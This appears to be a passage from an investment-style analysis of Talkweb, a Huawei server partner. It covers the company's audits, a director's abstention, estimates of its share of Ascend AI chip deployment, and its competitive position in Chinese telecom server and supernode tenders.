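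Talkweb also declared a small half-year dividend of 0.25 yuan per ten shares. Accumulated losses of 1.10 billion yuan at the end of 2025 had barred the parent company from paying dividends, but in April the board approved using reserves to cover losses and allow dividends. The payout therefore isn't necessarily a sign of better trading.

### How far to trust the figures

Grant Thornton's Chinese member firm audited the 2024 accounts and gave them a standard unqualified opinion. It treated the timing of revenue as one of two key audit matters, because managers might book sales early or late to meet a target. Auditors often choose this as a key matter, and it does not imply wrongdoing. The auditors checked samples of contracts, invoices, delivery notes and acceptance forms, looked closely at sales booked around the year's end, and asked important customers to confirm their dealings with Talkweb.

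The other key matter was goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired company exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. Talkweb had recorded 2.21 billion yuan of it and already written off all but 52 million, so the failed acquisitions of the 2010s can do little further damage to its profits.

An audit opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, not the rest of an annual report. The number of machines sold and the explanation for its fall appear in the management discussion, which the auditors read only for conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit. Revenue per unit therefore combines an audited figure with an unaudited one. The unit figures are at least consistent with each other, because opening stock plus production minus sales equals closing stock.

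The 2025 report also received a standard audit opinion. Talkweb had planned to publish it on 9 March 2026, but three days before that, it moved the date to 19 March because the work was heavy and the audit unfinished. The report came out on 28 April. That was a normal date for Talkweb, whose board had approved the previous year's report on 24 April, so the original plan may have been too ambitious, though missing two dates doesn't look good.

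At Talkweb's board meeting of 27 April 2026, the director Song Junyi abstained on all 19 items, while the other eight directors voted in favour. Song said each time that it was not possible for Song to judge the company's situation. The published summary of the annual report includes a warning to investors that Song can't guarantee its truth, accuracy or completeness.

Song didn't dispute any particular figure. The 19 items included routine ones, such as calling the annual shareholders' meeting, so the complaint seems to be about how much Song could learn about the company rather than about a specific figure such as server revenue. A director who feels unable to judge the company is still a reason for caution, particularly about the 2025 results. The abstention matters less for the 2024 figures on units, customers and suppliers, which come from the previous year's report, which the whole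 board vouched for.

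## Talkweb's share of Ascend deployment

Talkweb's training servers probably held between 1 and 11 percent of the Ascend training chips delivered in 2024, and the lower half of that range is more likely. The range is wide because Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it makes. Talkweb's share may well have fallen since then. In October 2026, five other companies split a China Mobile order for 20,480 AI chips.

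### An estimate for 2024

China Mobile's price implies a ceiling of about 870 Talkweb training servers for 2024, or about 7,000 chips at eight per server. The more realistic figure of 520 servers comes to about 4,200 chips.

China Mobile's 2024 tender covered 7,994 servers, which would hold about 64,000 chips, and all seven winners were Huawei partners. Some of those servers may have arrived after 2024, but China Telecom and various cities were also buying Ascend machines, so total Ascend deployment was probably well above 64,000 chips.

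| Assumed Ascend training chips delivered in 2024 | Talkweb's share at 4,200 chips | Talkweb's share at 7,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| 200,000 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The two larger totals only illustrate how the result changes and aren't estimates of Huawei's output. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 supernodes since that March. A supernode joins many accelerators into one machine, and this model holds up to 384 chips. Three hundred full supernodes would contain about 115,000 chips, and that counts only one product over about six months. Output may have grown a lot between 2024 and 2025, but 64,000 still looks low for all of 2024.

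The estimate depends most on the assumed total number of chips, and then on the assumed price of a server. At the lower price that China Unicom paid per AI server, Talkweb's upper limit would rise to about 20,000 chips, or 10 percent of a total of 200,000. The estimate leaves out the smaller Ascend chips on inference cards, which Talkweb could have sold in large numbers without much effect on its revenue.

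### Huakun Zhenyu and the other partners

Huakun Zhenyu, founded in 2020 and based in Mianyang, Sichuan, is the most useful comparison because it does much the same work as Talkweb on a larger scale. In China Mobile's 2024 tender, its share was twice Talkweb's. According to DIGITIMES's *Huakun deepens server cooperation with Huawei, targets overseas growth* (2026), Huawei supplies Huakun with processors, accelerator cards, software, production standards and reference designs. Huakun handles system design, manufacturing, testing and delivery.

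DIGITIMES ranks Huakun first in China's market for non-x86 servers in 2025, with a 13.7 percent share. Non-x86 servers, which include Kunpeng machines, don't use the type of processor made by Intel and AMD. gmt8press' *Huakun Zhenyu* (2026) gives the same share and a market size of 1.423 million servers, up 24.3 percent from 2024. Those figures come from Huakun's WeChat account, which attributes them to an unnamed international data company. DIGITIMES may be using the same data, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

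If the 13.7 percent is a share of units, Huakun sold about 195,000 servers in 2025. The growth rate implies a market of about 1.145 million non-x86 servers in 2024. Talkweb sold 11,940 machines that year, including PCs, so its share of that market was about 1 percent at most, and lower without the PCs.

The ranking is weak evidence of AI chip sales, however, because more than 80 percent of the 1.423 million servers were general-purpose machines, and a company could lead it while selling few accelerators. The telecom tenders, where Huakun has become the regular front-runner, are better evidence of its position in Ascend.

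Huakun is also expanding abroad. In 2025 it began using Hong Kong as an export base, and it has customers in South-East, Central and South Asia. DIGITIMES attributes part of the export growth to companies that want to run models such as DeepSeek on their own premises. Talkweb sells DeepSeek machines to the same kind of buyer within China.

Changjiang Computing, another winner of the 2024 China Mobile tender, has also pulled ahead of Talkweb. It won more than 4 billion yuan of telecom orders between January and late June 2026, according to 证券时报's *超16亿元 烽火通信旗下长江计算中标中国电信高性能服务器集中采购项目* (2026). Talkweb's total revenue for all of 2025 was 3.17 billion yuan. The two figures aren't equivalent, because orders can take a long time to become revenue.

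### China Telecom's order for 40,000 servers

No Talkweb company won any part of China Telecom's June 2026 order for 40,000 servers. Liu (2026) reported in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* that the purchase had a budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan, about $1.7 billion. The order consisted of 28,000 Arm servers and 12,000 "C86" servers, which use Chinese processors compatible with Intel's and AMD's.

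智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) lists the six companies selected for the Arm servers: Huakun Zhenyu, Powerleader, Changjiang Computing, Kunlun Technology, Baixin and China Great Wall. The first five also won shares of China Mobile's 2024 AI tender. ZTE, H3C, Inspur and Lenovo were the candidates for the C86 package.

Huawei did not bid, and China Telecom's notices didn't name the processors, but Liu found public links between all six Arm winners and Kunpeng. 快科技's *华为系大获全胜！中国电信4万台服务器采购完成* (2026) puts the value of the Arm package at about 8.16 billion yuan, 70.7 percent of the total. It reports eight bidders and five winners, rather than Liu's six. It doesn't name the losing bidders, so Talkweb may have bid and lost or not bid at all.

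The order shouldn't count towards Ascend deployment because the servers are general-purpose machines. The Arm package works out at about 290,000 yuan per server, roughly an eighth of the price in China Mobile's 2024 AI tender. Talkweb lost a chance to sell Kunpeng servers when it missed out on the package.

Losing one order does not mean that Talkweb has left the telecom market. In July 2026 China Mobile finished buying general-purpose servers for 17.7 billion yuan, according to C114通信网's *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026). That purchase was split into many lots, which gave smaller sellers more chances.

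### Supernodes

Telecom operators have begun to buy their largest AI systems as supernodes, which is a bigger problem for Talkweb than losing one order. The servers in an ordinary cluster are separate computers that exchange data over a network. The chips in a supernode have much faster links and can read memory in other servers almost as if it were their own.

Huawei does the engineering for those links, which is where most of the difficulty lies. Xu explained that copper cables could connect at most two cabinets, while optical cables reached further but weren't reliable enough. Huawei redesigned the optical parts and wrote its own protocol, UnifiedBus, to solve this.

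Huawei launched its Ascend 960 supernode on 17 September 2026. It connects up to 4,096 accelerator cards and performs 8 quintillion 8-bit calculations a second, according to 中关村在线's *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* (2026), which carries Huawei's announcement. The system uses near-packaged optics, which put the conversion between electrical signals and light close to the chips. Huawei says 5,500 of these optical units replace 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. A company whose skill is assembling boards into servers contributes little to this technology.

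Partners can still sell supernodes. In August 2026 China Mobile chose suppliers for 3,840 more Ascend cards in 480 computing nodes, which brought two rounds of purchases to over 10,000 cards and 3.35 billion yuan, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). Each node has eight cards, as Huawei's older training servers did. Suppliers still have to build the nodes, but the operator now buys them as parts of a larger machine. Changjiang Computing won more than 700 million yuan of China Mobile's supernode orders, 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目* (2026) reported.

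China Mobile's October order was larger, at between 11.6 and 11.7 billion yuan.

| Selected supplier | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huakun Zhenyu | 6,144 | 30% |
| Powerleader | 5,120 | 25% |
| Huaqi Zhihui | 4,096 | 20% |
| Baixin | 3,072 | 15% |
| Shenzhou Kuntai | 2,048 | 10% |

Huakun's share of this order contains nearly as many chips as Talkweb could have sold, at most, in training servers in all of 2024, assuming China Mobile's price. The October order is very probably for Ascend, since four of the five suppliers won the 2024 tender as Huawei partners. The fifth, Huaqi Zhihui, builds on Kunpeng and Ascend, according to *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026), an investment commentary from 中金在线.

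The product lists in Talkweb's 2024 and 2025 reports do not include a Zhaohan supernode. Talkweb may have lacked a suitable product, failed to get chips or lost on price. Financing could also have been an obstacle, because even the smallest share was worth about 1.17 billion yuan before tax, more than a third of Talkweb's 2025 revenue, and China Mobile wanted delivery in 30 days. But the bank credit that Talkweb's board agreed to seek in April would have covered that amount several times over.

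The next large order could be harder still for a small partner to win. China Telecom is inviting bids by 7 December 2026 for supernode equipment with 5,248 servers, at a ceiling of 25.8 billion yuan including tax. 中金在线 reports that only manufacturers may bid, and that the winners must pass a performance test of the whole cluster at their own expense. If there are two winners, they will split the order 70–30 or 60–40. In 2024 Talkweb placed seventh in China Mobile's bidding and won almost 9 percent of the order, but seventh place would not win any share of an order split between two bidders.

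Huawei's partners may lose that order to Huawei's competitors. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major computing vendor, including Lenovo and Sugon, showed a supernode at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026.

Single servers still have a market. Xu said Huawei would sell the Ascend 950PR, a chip for inference and recommendation systems, on separate cards as well as in supernodes. Buyers of Talkweb's inference servers and all-in-one machines don't need thousands of chips, but their orders are usually small, and Huakun also sells inference servers.

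Huawei has opened its interconnect protocol and Kunpeng mainboards to partners so that they can also build supernodes from general-purpose processors. According to IT168's promotional article *宝德计算鲲鹏超节点规模化商用落地* (2026), Powerleader won an order worth more than 700 million yuan to supply Kunpeng supernodes to the online retailer JD.com. Talkweb already builds Kunpeng servers, so it may find it easier to enter the supernode market with Kunpeng than with Ascend, though this would not increase its share of AI chips.

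### Does Huawei need Talkweb?

The partners might sell Ascend chips to customers Huawei wouldn't otherwise reach, or they might be interchangeable assemblers of machines Huawei would have sold anyway. If another partner would have filled Talkweb's orders, 7,000 chips sold through Talkweb don't mean 7,000 more chips in use.

The telecom orders mostly fit the second description. Huaqi Zhihui, a subsidiary of the security camera maker Dahua, dates only from 2022, yet it won a fifth of China Mobile's October order. Kunlun Technology, which had the largest share in 2024, won none of it. Suppliers with scarce skills would be harder to replace. Huakun sells a server called the AT800 (Model 9000) A2, and the name's similarity to Huawei's own Atlas 800 (model 9000) suggests a common design. Talkweb's thin hardware margin and its purchases from Huakun also fit that description.

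Connections may still matter, even among assemblers. China Mobile owns more than 5 percent of Dahua, so Huaqi's award was a related-party deal, much like Talkweb's contract in Guizhou. This makes the award weaker evidence that any newcomer could have won, though it doesn't show favouritism.

Talkweb has a better case outside the telecom tenders. It has local-government shareholders, and some of its hardware buyers, such as the water ministry, were already working with it on software. Huawei might have reached the ministry through another partner, but Talkweb had an advantage there. Partners also use their own money to cover the period between paying for boards and collecting from customers, which spares Huawei some of the cost of growth.

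Huawei doesn't publish its chip allocations, so it is harder to judge how much Talkweb's sales depend on them. Xu expects chip manufacturing in mainland China to lag behind for a relatively long time, and if Ascend chips are scarce, Huawei's choice of which partner to supply could decide who can fill an order. The tender results are consistent with that, but also with Talkweb making worse bids.

US export controls also affect Talkweb through Huawei's chip supply. In 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. Talkweb is exposed to any resulting shortage of Huawei chips, whether or not it is on a US list itself. Listing Talkweb or Xiangjiang Kunpeng would restrict their own purchases of American parts and software.
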